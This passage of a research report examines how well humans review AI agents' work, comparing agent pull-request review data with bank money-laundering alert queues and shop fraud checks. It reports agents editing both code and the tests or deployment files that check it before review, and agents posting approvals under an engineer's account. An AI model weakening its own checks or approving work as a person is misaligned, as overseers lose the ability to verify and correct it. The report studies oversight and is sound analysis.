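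Yan's small experiment with real people doesn't support Turan's effect. One group decided on all 18 of the agent's actions. For another group, a model first approved eight harmless actions, and people decided on the other ten, seven of which were overreach. The second group had fewer decisions and a much larger share of them were bad, so it should have blocked more. It blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the first group's 59.6%. However, 18 decisions may be too few to tire anyone, and some people welcomed actions that Yan counted as overreach. For example, nearly nine in ten of the first group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Turan's effect is plausible for long queues, but his percentages are not a sound basis for setting a reviewer's daily quota.

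### Measuring real examination

A company can start checking whether its reviewers examine what they sign off by looking at how long they take. Software already records when a reviewer opens and closes an item. A 500-word entry takes two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so an approval after four seconds shows that the reviewer didn't read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have been away from her desk. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code.

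Clicks and keystrokes would be a worse measure of scrutiny than time. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Asking reviewers how confident they are would reveal almost nothing. Asking how thoroughly they had checked worked slightly better, but only when the researchers compared each person's answer with their usual rating.

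Planting errors directly tests whether reviewers recognize them. In after-the-fact review, a company could add a fictitious refund to the log, with a customer's message that doesn't match the amount, and see whether the reviewer tries to cancel it. The payment must not exist, so that missing or cancelling it has no effect. Such tests need a fair number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of similar errors, at 95% confidence. With one planted error per person, Anthropic could measure its testers as a group but learn almost nothing about any one of them.

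Planting errors also changes what it measures, because reviewers then see mistakes more often. This may help them catch more. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people missed fewer rare targets when researchers mixed in trials with known targets and told them afterwards how they had done, but the benefit depended on how often those trials contained the same kind of target. A company that plants only wrong refund amounts may train its staff to look for those, and then overestimate how well they catch other errors. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower answers and searching in pairs, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. The bursts also produced more false alarms, which may lead reviewers who can undo actions to reverse correct ones.

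The third method is to have a second person review some of the same items without seeing the first person's decision, because seeing it would make her more likely to agree. The share of the errors she finds that the first reviewer also found is an estimate of the share of all errors that the first reviewer catches. This method can be checked against Anthropic's data, where the right answers are known. If the classifier acts as the second reviewer, it finds 937 dangerous commands, 137 of which the testers had also refused. The estimate is therefore 14.6%, while the true rate is 13.6%. It is slightly too high because some commands were easier than others for both to spot. Two people with the same training would probably miss more of the same errors than a person and a classifier would, which would make the estimate less accurate.

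Careful reviewers can also disagree. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Someone has to settle such disagreements before counting them as misses.

Rechecking approved items turns up few mistakes when mistakes are rare. If 1% of actions are wrong and the first reviewer misses 60% of those, about six in every 1,000 approved items still contain a mistake. A second reviewer who rechecks 500 of them will see about three mistakes and, if she is no better than the first, catch about one. A company can learn more from each hour of review by starting with mistakes found some other way. When a customer complains about a refund, for example, the company can check the log to see whether anyone approved it, who did,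 and how many seconds they took.

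## Human review of code written by agents

Software developers routinely record who approved each change, and open-source projects publish these records along with their code. Researchers can therefore see what agents changed in thousands of projects, who commented, and whether anyone later reversed a change.

### Merging, reverting and committing first

A software project keeps its code in a repository, which stores every earlier version. To change the code, someone works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a page that shows each line added or removed. Tests usually run automatically, and people or AI tools can comment. A human maintainer then decides whether to merge the change into the project or reject it (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*). If a merged change is wrong, someone can revert it by adding a new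 change that restores the old lines.

A pull request from an agent falls between approval in advance and review afterwards. The agent has finished the work, so a reviewer can run the result instead of predicting what it will do, but the change doesn't affect the project until someone merges it. Agents write code far faster than anyone reads it. Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace only because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it.

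Some projects have long merged changes first and reviewed them later. The developers of the Apache web server adopted this practice, called commit-then-review, in the 1990s. A slide titled *Commit-then-Review 1998* lists the problems they hoped to ease, including developers' fragmented time and a mismatch between reviews and working hours. Trusted developers could add changes to the shared code before anyone reviewed them. The project expected its core developers to read every commit (a saved change), and any of them could veto one and have it removed.

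In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) studied the emails that followed code commits. About 8% of Apache's 32,000 commits drew a reply. Apache developers replied only when they had something to add, so the researchers treat a reply as a sign of a possible problem. Across the projects that reviewed code after it was committed, half of the first replies came within two to four hours and three-quarters within 13 hours. Only 2–3% of issues came up after more than a week. At Apache and two similar projects, the number of reviews rose with the number of commits, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82. Reviewers apparently kept up, although one Apache developer had feared that the practice would become "commit-then-whatever."

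The study counts problems that people raised in reply to a commit, so it doesn't show that reviewers found 97% of all mistakes within a week. People would normally report a fault discovered a year later as a separate bug. The conditions were also favourable. The median commit under review changed only 12 to 35 lines, its author had already earned the project's trust, and the busiest reviewers, who took part in 72% of Apache's reviews, knew the code well.

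### Merges without human review

The broadest study of agents' pull requests is *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses the histories of 2,860 public projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent changes that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human changes, which stayed near 14%.

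The same study reports that the average project merged 34.5% of its agent changes and 30.5% of its human ones without human review. These figures are higher mainly because every project counts equally. Suppose a large project merges 900 changes, 90 of them unreviewed, and a hobbyist merges 100, 60 of them unreviewed. Then 15% of all the changes are unreviewed, but the two projects' rates, 10% and 60%, average 35%.

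The per-project figures also cover the whole period, including the early months when most agent changes went unreviewed. Those months affect the figure for agents but hardly change the one for people, whose review rate was steady. Nearly all of the gap between 14% and 30.5% for people must therefore come from the weighting, so projects with few changes review a smaller share of them.

The pooled figure better measures how many agent changes are merged without review, while the per-project average better reflects how projects behave. Even that average is misleading, because a minority of projects that reviewed very little pulled it up, while the median project left almost nothing unreviewed in any month. The share of projects with agent changes that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

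Projects that skip reviews seem to decide which ones to skip partly by risk. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This is sensible if a faulty test does less damage than a faulty payment system. But developers rely on tests to catch mistakes, so an agent that weakens a test can make later errors harder to notice.

Changes to the files that control testing and deployment carry a similar risk. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examined changes from June and July 2025 in which agents edited both these files and the application. Between 43% and 56% of these changes, depending on the dataset, were merged without outside review, in a median time of under 31 minutes. An agent could therefore alter both the code and the checks on it before anyone reviewed them.

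Even among contributors without permission to merge changes, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for people. If people reviewed 73% of human changes, odds that much lower would mean they reviewed about 50% of agents' changes. These data predate most of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found.

### Who does the reviewing

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no review of any kind. In projects where agents could be compared with people, 29% of agents' pull requests and 35% of people's had no review. The paper's counts imply that the figure for agents was 74% in the other projects. Much of the apparent neglect of agents' work therefore comes from projects that review little of it, rather than from reviewers being more lenient with agents than with colleagues.

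Other AI tools did most of the reviewing, and 59% of reviewed agent pull requests had only AI reviewers. In the comparable projects, people helped review about 30% of agent pull requests and 31% of human ones. But 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix this" or "run the tests," compared with under 2% on human work. The remaining comments include both detailed criticism and one-word thanks, so these counts are weak evidence of how carefully people read the code.

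Agarwal and colleagues looked at which people took part. Their averages per project are:

| Human participation in the review | Agent changes | Human changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agent changes reviewed by someone other than the author depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who invoked it counts as a separate reviewer, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48% for human changes. If the agent is only a tool, that developer is reviewing her own work, and the share falls to 25.4%.

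A developer who reviews an agent's code didn't write it, so she may notice mistakes that its author would overlook. She also knows better than anyone what she asked for. But if she asked for the wrong thing, she is unlikely to notice that mistake when she reviews the code.

Projects also merge agent changes faster than human changes. In May 2025 the median time to merge was about 20 minutes for agent changes and five hours for human changes. By early 2026 the medians were two to three hours and about eight hours. Half of agent changes had no review comments, compared with 38% of human changes. A quick merge may mean that nobody read the code, or that the developer had read it before opening the pull request.

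### Whether reviewers grow laxer

Projects may review more of what agents write while each reviewer takes less care. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during a seven-month period in 2025. They compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. (Most reviews only left comments.) Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of people's reviews to the last tenth.

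Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals of agents' changes. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents deserve more trust, growing backlogs may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. The researchers favour habit because comments fell as approvals rose, and fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates had risen most. Approval of human changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

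The drop in comments is weaker evidence of less careful review than it seems. People comment mainly when they find something wrong, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if everyone read just as carefully. Yu and colleagues found that later pull requests weren't smaller, but they didn't measure whether the code was better, and they acknowledge that better code would justify the extra approvals. Someone would have to plant errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, to tell whether the code improved or reviewers became less careful.

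Both results could be true, although Agarwal and colleagues present theirs as the opposite of Yu and colleagues'. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether any person had reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what regular reviewers did when they reviewed one. A project's reviewers could go from reading half of its agent changes carefully to reading nearly all of them quickly. Yu's data also end in July 2025, before most of the increase in the share of changes that people reviewed.

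The median time before a review arrived also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably leaving agents' changes in the queue for longer rather than spending more time reading them.

### Silent readers and empty approvals

Repository data probably understate how much people review agents' code, although nobody knows by how much. Reviews don't always leave a trace. At Apache, someone who read a commit and found nothing wrong normally left no record. A developer can likewise read an agent's code in her own editor and have the agent correct mistakes before she opens the pull request. The repository will then show a change that she merged within minutes and without discussion.

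An approval doesn't prove that a person reviewed the change. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where he is the technical lead. The company required someone other than the author to approve every change to its main code. From 3 October 2026, all 263 changes in his count met the rule. For 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by him.

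Manji doesn't claim that all 71 went unconsidered by a person. Sometimes he had made the decision and the agent passed it on, and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent, but he didn't record which ones he had decided himself. For 57 of the 71, there were signs that an agent had helped write the change, so an apparent review by a colleague may have been one agent checking another's work.

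Manji could find these cases only because he had the agents' session logs, which outside researchers don't have. We can't apply his 27% to other companies, since his team has three engineers and works in an unusual way. But anyone who counts approvals by account could make the same mistake.

One of the two colleagues who approved his changes uses agents to read the code and draft the review, then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post. This engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so both changes were merged without the fix.

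### What developers say they check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before starting an agent, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. The developers found agents' code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. But code can pass its tests and still be wrong, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

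Two engineers at Bashi AI similarly told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something beyond the code itself, such as real data or extreme values, and that just reading the changed lines had added little. One ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automatic run had passed.

A larger survey suggests that review is common but often shallow. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by the publisher LeadDev. In it, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understand what a change is for without following every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects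 of a change could spread.

In the same survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that people can't keep up. The answers are still worth considering, but they are opinions about workload rather than measurements of it.

Measurements suggest that agents' code takes somewhat more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human code. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, respondents were more willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, came with an explanation and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer for it later.

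### After the merge

If people were approving many bad changes, they might have to revert more of them later. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for reverts within 90 days of merging, using changes from December 2024 to July 2025.

| Author of the change | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---:|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
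| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the figures for Codex and Devin differ from the human rate by more than chance would explain. Developers choose which agent gets which task, so Codex may have had easier work. Kraishan found the reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the file that each change altered most. This method misses corrections not labelled as reverts and could count reverts of other changes to the same file.

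Codex had the fewest reverts but also the least review, and only 5.4% of its pull requests had review records. This could support Monperrus, who argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents are now good enough to make human code review unnecessary. It could also mean that people noticed fewer of Codex's mistakes because they rarely reviewed its code.

Other evidence supports some caution. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic code checker on 1,210 bug fixes by agents that projects had merged, and found that the fixes had introduced new problems, including some severe bugs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab in which developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but their changes to agents' code were more often corrections.

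Reverting a mistake is easy inside a repository, though later changes that build on it may need fixing too. Undoing what the code has done in a live system is much harder. If an agent changes the furniture shop's checkout so that it charges for delivery twice, a developer can restore the old code in a minute, but the shop still has to refund everyone who bought something in the meantime. If the change deleted customer records, restoring the code won't bring them back.

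A team can therefore often revert merged code before it affects customers, as long as the company has not deployed it. At Bashi AI, 43 of the 71 changes with agent-submitted approvals had reached the live product by mid-October. The team could still revert the other 28 before any customer used them. A company that deploys every merge automatically has no interval in which to do this. Even if its reviewers matched Apache's pace, where a quarter of first replies took more than nine hours, some mistakes would affect customers for most of a working day.

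### Keeping pace

In public projects, human review had roughly kept pace with agents by early 2026, if that means a person took part before the merge. It is much less certain that people examined the code as carefully as before. The data also predate the always-on agents of autumn 2026, and public projects may differ from companies such as Anthropic, where commits per engineer have risen fivefold.

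Pull requests also make it easier to keep review coverage high. Changes wait when reviewers fall behind, so the first effect of overload is delay. Merge times for agent changes lengthened, and in LeadDev's survey 38% of respondents said review had become slower since they adopted AI tools, while 25% said it had become faster. If review happened after the fact, a similar delay would leave unreviewed changes in use.

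Apache is the better precedent for that arrangement, but its reviewers had much less to read. The project averaged about 63 commits a week in the years Rigby and colleagues studied, and 16 people reviewed them in a typical month. Bashi AI merged about 129 pull requests a week once its approval rule took effect, and two engineers and the technical lead's agents reviewed them. The pull request Manji picked as typical changed 922 lines, at least 26 times the median commit in Rigby's projects. The comparison is rough because a pull request can combine several commits. Still, a team that wanted Apache's results would have to make its agents' changes far smaller or find many more reviewers.

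## Money-laundering alerts at banks

Banks have reviewed payments after the fact for decades, on a much larger scale than any software project. They let most payments through without a person's approval. Software then searches the records for signs of money laundering (moving criminal proceeds to hide their origin), and staff investigate what it flags. In the US, the Bank Secrecy Act requires this work. When a bank does it badly, regulators and prosecutors publish detailed accounts of its queues, staffing and internal memos.

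### From payment to report

The monitoring software at US Bank, the country's fifth-largest bank, produced alerts in two ways, according to facts the bank admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice in 2018. Once a month, a scoring model rated each transaction by how unusual it was for that customer, and a high enough score produced an alert. Separately, 22 fixed rules searched for known warning signs, and a match with any rule also produced an alert.

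At a typical bank, a first-level analyst compares each alert with the customer's normal activity and closes it if there is an innocent explanation. Otherwise the bank opens a case, and an investigator examines related accounts and may ask the customer's banker about the payments. If the bank still suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more, it must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

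Federal rules give a bank 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. That period starts when the bank detects facts that may justify a report, which usually happens during the review, not when the software raises the alert. A bank can therefore file every report within 30 days of detection while other alerts wait unopened for months. Regulators expect banks to deal with alerts promptly but set no fixed deadline.

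One alert at US Bank shows how the deadline can undermine the review. In April 2011, the software flagged cash withdrawals from an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender later convicted of racketeering and money laundering. An analyst found a series of $50,000 payments from Tucker's lending companies and 17 withdrawals of up to $250,000, and sent the branch a list of questions. An employee there replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship." With the 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without filing a report, although nobody had explained the cash. A count of overdue alerts would not have revealed the problem, because closing the alert without a report still met the deadline.

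### How many alerts lead nowhere

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, collected 2017 figures from 19 institutions, which reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. A higher share of alerts led to reports at US Bank when it had to recheck six months of transactions without its earlier limits on alerts. The recheck produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports, or one for every 11 alerts.

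By this measure, between 91% and 96% of alerts are false positives. But the measure depends on banks' own decisions, and a bank seldom learns whether a customer was laundering money. Analysts close some alerts that deserve a report, as in the Tucker case. They may also report harmless customers, because regulators fine banks for failing to file reports. The figures are a more reliable guide to workload. Staff have to read 11 to 25 alerts for each report they file, which creates a risk of alert fatigue.

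### Backlogs and late reports

Review falls behind most visibly when alerts pile up. In 2012, US Senate investigators reported that HSBC's American bank had at one point accumulated more than 17,000 unreviewed alerts.

HSBC paid a record fine that year and spent the following years on probation. More than a dozen former compliance officers interviewed for ICIJ's *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine* said that during those years the bank still didn't give them enough time to investigate suspicious transactions properly, and that foreign branches often ignored their requests for information about customers. These are former employees' recollections, but any company clearing a backlog risks hurrying its reviews.

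Banks in Germany must report suspicions of money laundering immediately so that the authorities can act quickly if necessary, according to a statement from the financial regulator BaFin quoted by Nordot. In June 2021, BaFin fined the online bank N26 €4.25 million for late reports. BaFin (2021) referred to a "high number" of late reports, while N26 counted almost 50 from 2019 and 2020, according to FF News' *N26 fined 4.25 million euros for money laundering*. If N26's count is right, the fine was more than €85,000 per late report.

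BaFin also limited N26's growth, which it said would let the bank put more resources into monitoring. But heise online's *Violation of money laundering regulations* reports that N26 was systematically late again in 2022 and had to pay another €9.2 million. A limit on growth slows the rise in workload, but N26 already had seven million customers' payments to monitor.

The largest recent case is Bank of America's. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (October 2026), the bank admitted violating the Bank Secrecy Act. According to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*, the penalty was $1.2 billion, of which FinCEN credited $750 million to a separate penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks. The Treasury said the bank had reported more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions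 late and had left some activity uninvestigated for long periods, according to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*. The bank had also relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other banks to find suspicious activity. Such tips tend to come late, as they did in ACFE's fraud cases.

Bank of America said it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems. A lack of money may not have been the only obstacle, since investigators also found that key staff lacked training and that internal audits had missed long-standing faults.

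### Fitting the alerts to the staff

US Bank avoided a large backlog by generating fewer alerts. When it installed its software in 2004, the vendor recommended a fixed number of alerts a month instead of a threshold based on risk. The scoring model produced 1,500 alerts a month at first. By 2009 the bank had cut this to 500, even though it had grown.

The bank's internal memos usually justified the cuts as freeing investigators for alerts from the fixed rules, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But the bank also capped alerts from the six fixed rules that produced the most, which weakened this justification. For several rules covering wire transfers, staff picked which alerts to investigate, and the bank had no written procedure for this until its regulator asked about it in 2014. In June 2013, the wire report listed more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates.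 The bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.2%.

The bank based the caps on the number of staff. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators. In a December 2009 memo, its anti-money-laundering officer predicted 47% more suspicious activity reports than in 2007, with 15.6% more staff, and described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin." After a second memo, the bank hired two investigators. When employees proposed reviewing customers who were the subject of subpoenas, which would have added 340 alerts a month, the officer answered that this wasn't practical until there were people to work on the alerts.

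A new officer who arrived in 2012 ordered the bank to stop limiting the scoring model's alerts. The bank removed the limit in February 2013 and replaced it with a score threshold. Staffing still determined how much the bank reviewed, because it chose a threshold that produced nearly the same number of alerts, between 380 and 610 a month.

FinCEN fined the bank $185 million in 2018. When it later penalised one of the bank's officials, FinCEN said the bank had lacked the staff to review even the reduced number of alerts.

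### Testing below the threshold

US Bank knew from below-threshold testing that it was missing suspicious activity. In this kind of test, investigators take a sample of activity that scored slightly too low to produce an alert and review it as they would an alert. If they find hardly anything to report, the threshold is probably low enough, but if they find a lot, the bank is leaving suspicious activity unreviewed.

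By October 2009, US Bank had tested 47 of the alerts it was discarding, all less than 10% outside the threshold, and 17 of them led to a report. That is 36%, although the bank's memo gives the figure as 26%. Because the sample was small, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 24% to 50%. Even 24% is six times the average rate for alerts that were reviewed at the 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey.

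Later results were worse. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests wrote that over the previous year, 30% to 80% of the tested items had led to reports, depending on the rule. The committee in charge of the settings wanted to lower the thresholds but had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. The bank stopped testing in April 2012.

According to the minutes, the bank stopped the tests because most of the customers they identified would eventually cross the threshold and get a review anyway. In the small sample behind this claim, fewer than half had done so, and the claim ignored the delay before those customers were reviewed. The bank later admitted that it stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it didn't have the resources to address.

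A short queue can be a bad sign. If a bank's software finds 5,000 payments a month that are risky enough to check, but its staff can check only 500, the bank can send all 5,000 to staff or raise the threshold until only 500 remain. Raising the threshold shortens the queue but leaves the other 4,500 payments unchecked.

| | Alerts sent to staff per month | Checked per month | Backlog after a year | Share checked on time |
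|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All risky payments | 5,000 | 500 | 54,000 | 10% at most |
| Only the 500 highest scores | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% |

Either way, 4,500 risky payments a month go unchecked. If the bank can't hire anyone, the higher threshold is better because staff then spend their time on the highest scores. But it also removes the evidence that the bank needs more people. It moves the loss from one of the four factors, "reached in time," which managers usually measure, to another, "selected for review," which they often don't.

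A company that reviews its agents' work can make the same mistake. If the furniture shop's owner asks to see only refunds above £500, she will finish her short list every morning but miss the £400 refund for a £40 lamp. She could find out whether to lower the limit by reading a few refunds between £300 and £500 each week.

The test samples only activity near the threshold, so it can miss suspicious activity elsewhere. US Bank's later recheck, which covered more kinds of activity, produced one report for every 11 alerts, a much lower rate than the tests had found. The lower rate would be expected if the most suspicious of the missing alerts were just below the threshold. A bank that lowers its threshold step by step, testing each time, will therefore reach a point where further alerts aren't worth reading.

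### Payments that nobody monitored

The main problem at TD Bank was that its software never scored most payments, which below-threshold testing would not have revealed. The bank deliberately left out all transactions through the domestic automated clearing house (the system behind US bank debits and direct deposits), most cheques and many other types of transaction. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

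That percentage counts transactions. By value, the unmonitored share was 74%, or $18.3 trillion across about 14.6 billion transactions, according to the International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*. These figures imply that the average unmonitored transaction was about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. The bank was sensibly watching larger payments more closely, but the unmonitored payments included high-risk ones. The 92% refers only to automatic monitoring, and a bank teller could still report a customer who behaved suspiciously.

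Cost was a large part of the reason. TD Bank's executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm," under which budgets, including the one for preventing money laundering, were not supposed to rise from year to year. The bank postponed or cancelled improvements, and its monitoring hardly changed from 2014 to 2022, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, according to the US attorney general's speech, transcribed in Rev's *Merrick Garland Announces Legal Actions Against TD Bank*. Bank employees helped at least one of the networks, so better software might not have stopped all the laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay about $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case.

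Anyone could have found this gap by comparing the number of payments the bank processed with the number its software scanned. The same comparison works for AI agents. If they took 50,000 actions in a week and the monitoring system received 4,000, reviewers can learn little about the other 46,000 from statistics on those 4,000.

### More freedom to set priorities

US regulators are considering whether to give banks more room to decide what to leave unread. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed rules that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk activity. Regulators would no longer second-guess a bank's reasonable decisions about where to put its resources, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). If a bank had set up a proper programme but run it badly, regulators could act only on "significant or systemic" failures. The Federal Reserve made a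 similar proposal in July (Campbell, 2026, *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation*). FinCEN's plan was still a proposal in October, and people in the industry disagreed about whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker (Haque, 2026, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*).

There is a good case for the change. When 24 of 25 alerts lead nowhere, a bank that reads fewer of them may catch more crime, because its investigators have time for the cases that matter. But the word "reasonable" is a problem. US Bank could hardly have defended its caps as reasonable, because its own tests had shown that they were hiding suspicious activity. A bank that never ran such tests would have less evidence against it. Unless regulators ask for below-threshold tests, the new rules could give banks a reason to avoid them.

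Regulators have kept imposing large fines. In March 2026, FinCEN fined the broker Canaccord Genuity $80 million, partly because its monitoring had too few resources for the risks the firm took. American Express was fined $350 million in October over alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over about a decade, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. But fines don't reliably solve the problem. UBS's US brokerage arm had to pay $125 million in August because it had largely ignored a 2018 order, Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fincen fines UBS $125M for money-laundering recidivism*.

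### After the money has gone

Even a bank that meets every reporting deadline rarely gets the money back. US Bank's model scored transactions once a month, so it might not score a 1 March payment until the end of the month. If an analyst recognised the payment as suspicious in the middle of April, the bank would have until the middle of May to report it, or the middle of June if it couldn't identify a suspect. By comparison, the sender of a mistaken bank debit has five banking days to reverse it.

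Nobody involved in the payment is likely to ask for it back, either. When a criminal pays an accomplice, both want the payment to go through. By contrast, the furniture shop's owner wants her £360 returned, and a customer she had overcharged would complain.

A review that comes too late to stop one payment can still prevent later ones. The bank can close the account, and the police can freeze what is left in it or prosecute the owner. Tucker's companies made about five million loans between 2008 and 2012, at interest rates that reached 700% or more, so ending the business a year sooner would have prevented about a million loans. A report in 2011 might not have ended it sooner, because regulators had already sent the bank subpoenas about Tucker's companies, and he kept opening accounts until 2013.

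The formula for the share of wrong actions undone omits this benefit. Late review is most valuable when the same person or agent will act again, and nearly worthless for a single mistake that nobody can reverse. An overloaded refund team should still skip expired refunds while others wait, but reading a sample of the expired ones later could reveal that an agent has misunderstood the refund policy.

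It is hard to measure how much the reports deter criminals. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the banks that kept track heard back from law enforcement about a median of 4% of their reports. Investigators may search the others later without telling the bank, so the share that proves useful is probably higher. But analysts who hear nothing can't learn which of their decisions were right. One of the former HSBC officers asked ICIJ's reporters why the bank was filing reports at all, since "nothing is actually being done."

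### Software that closes alerts

With so many false positives, banks have an obvious reason to let software close alerts before anyone reads them. Google, which sells such a system, said in 2023 that it had helped HSBC find two to four times as much suspicious activity with 60% fewer alerts. If so, each alert was five to ten times as likely to be worth reading. But Google was describing its own product, and its figures count only the activity that people went on to confirm, so they don't measure how much the software missed.

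Community Federal Savings Bank, a small New York bank that had greatly expanded its payment processing since 2020, used an automated system to sort its alerts. In an April 2026 *Consent Order*, the OCC, a US bank regulator, found that faults in the system's logic, data and methods had led it to close alerts that people should have reviewed. The system closed "a very high percentage" of all alerts. The bank's internal auditor had failed to identify weaknesses in the monitoring programme, and the OCC ordered an independent consultant to look for suspicious activity that the bank hadn't reported. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

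The order is weak evidence about AI in particular because it doesn't specify whether the system used machine learning or fixed rules. A high closure rate also isn't wrong in itself. If one alert in 25 deserves a report, a perfect filter would close 96% of alerts. Two banks could therefore have the same closure rate even if one bank's filter is excellent and the other's closes most of the alerts that deserve a report.

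To estimate how many alerts the software wrongly closed, staff have to recheck a random sample of the closed ones. Suppose the software closes 9,600 of 10,000 alerts a month and passes on 400. If staff recheck 200 of the closed alerts and find nothing to report, up to 1.5% of all the closed alerts could still deserve a report, at 95% confidence, which is as many as 144 missed reports a month. If they recheck 2,000 and find nothing, the limit falls to about 14, but they have then rechecked five times as many alerts as the software passed on to them.

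The bank would still read 2,400 alerts that month instead of 10,000, and it could recheck fewer in later months if little changed. But much had changed at Community Federal, which had taken on more payments and more foreign business. According to the OCC, it had not adequately adjusted the thresholds that produced its alerts.

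## Manual fraud review in online shops

Banks usually investigate a suspicious payment after the money has gone, but an online shop can often check an order before it ships, while cancelling it is still easy. After the order ships, the shop has little chance of getting the goods back from a thief.

### From checkout to chargeback

When a customer pays, software gives the order a risk score. Depending on the score, the shop accepts the order, rejects it or holds it for a person to review. The reviewer checks evidence such as the customer's earlier orders and the delivery address, then approves or cancels the order. At Microsoft, held orders went first to the bank that had issued the card, and reviewers saw only those the bank authorised, according to *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018).

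If someone pays with a stolen card, the cardholder may notice weeks later and dispute the payment. The bank then takes the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. The shop usually loses both the goods and the payment, unless the bank verified the buyer at checkout.

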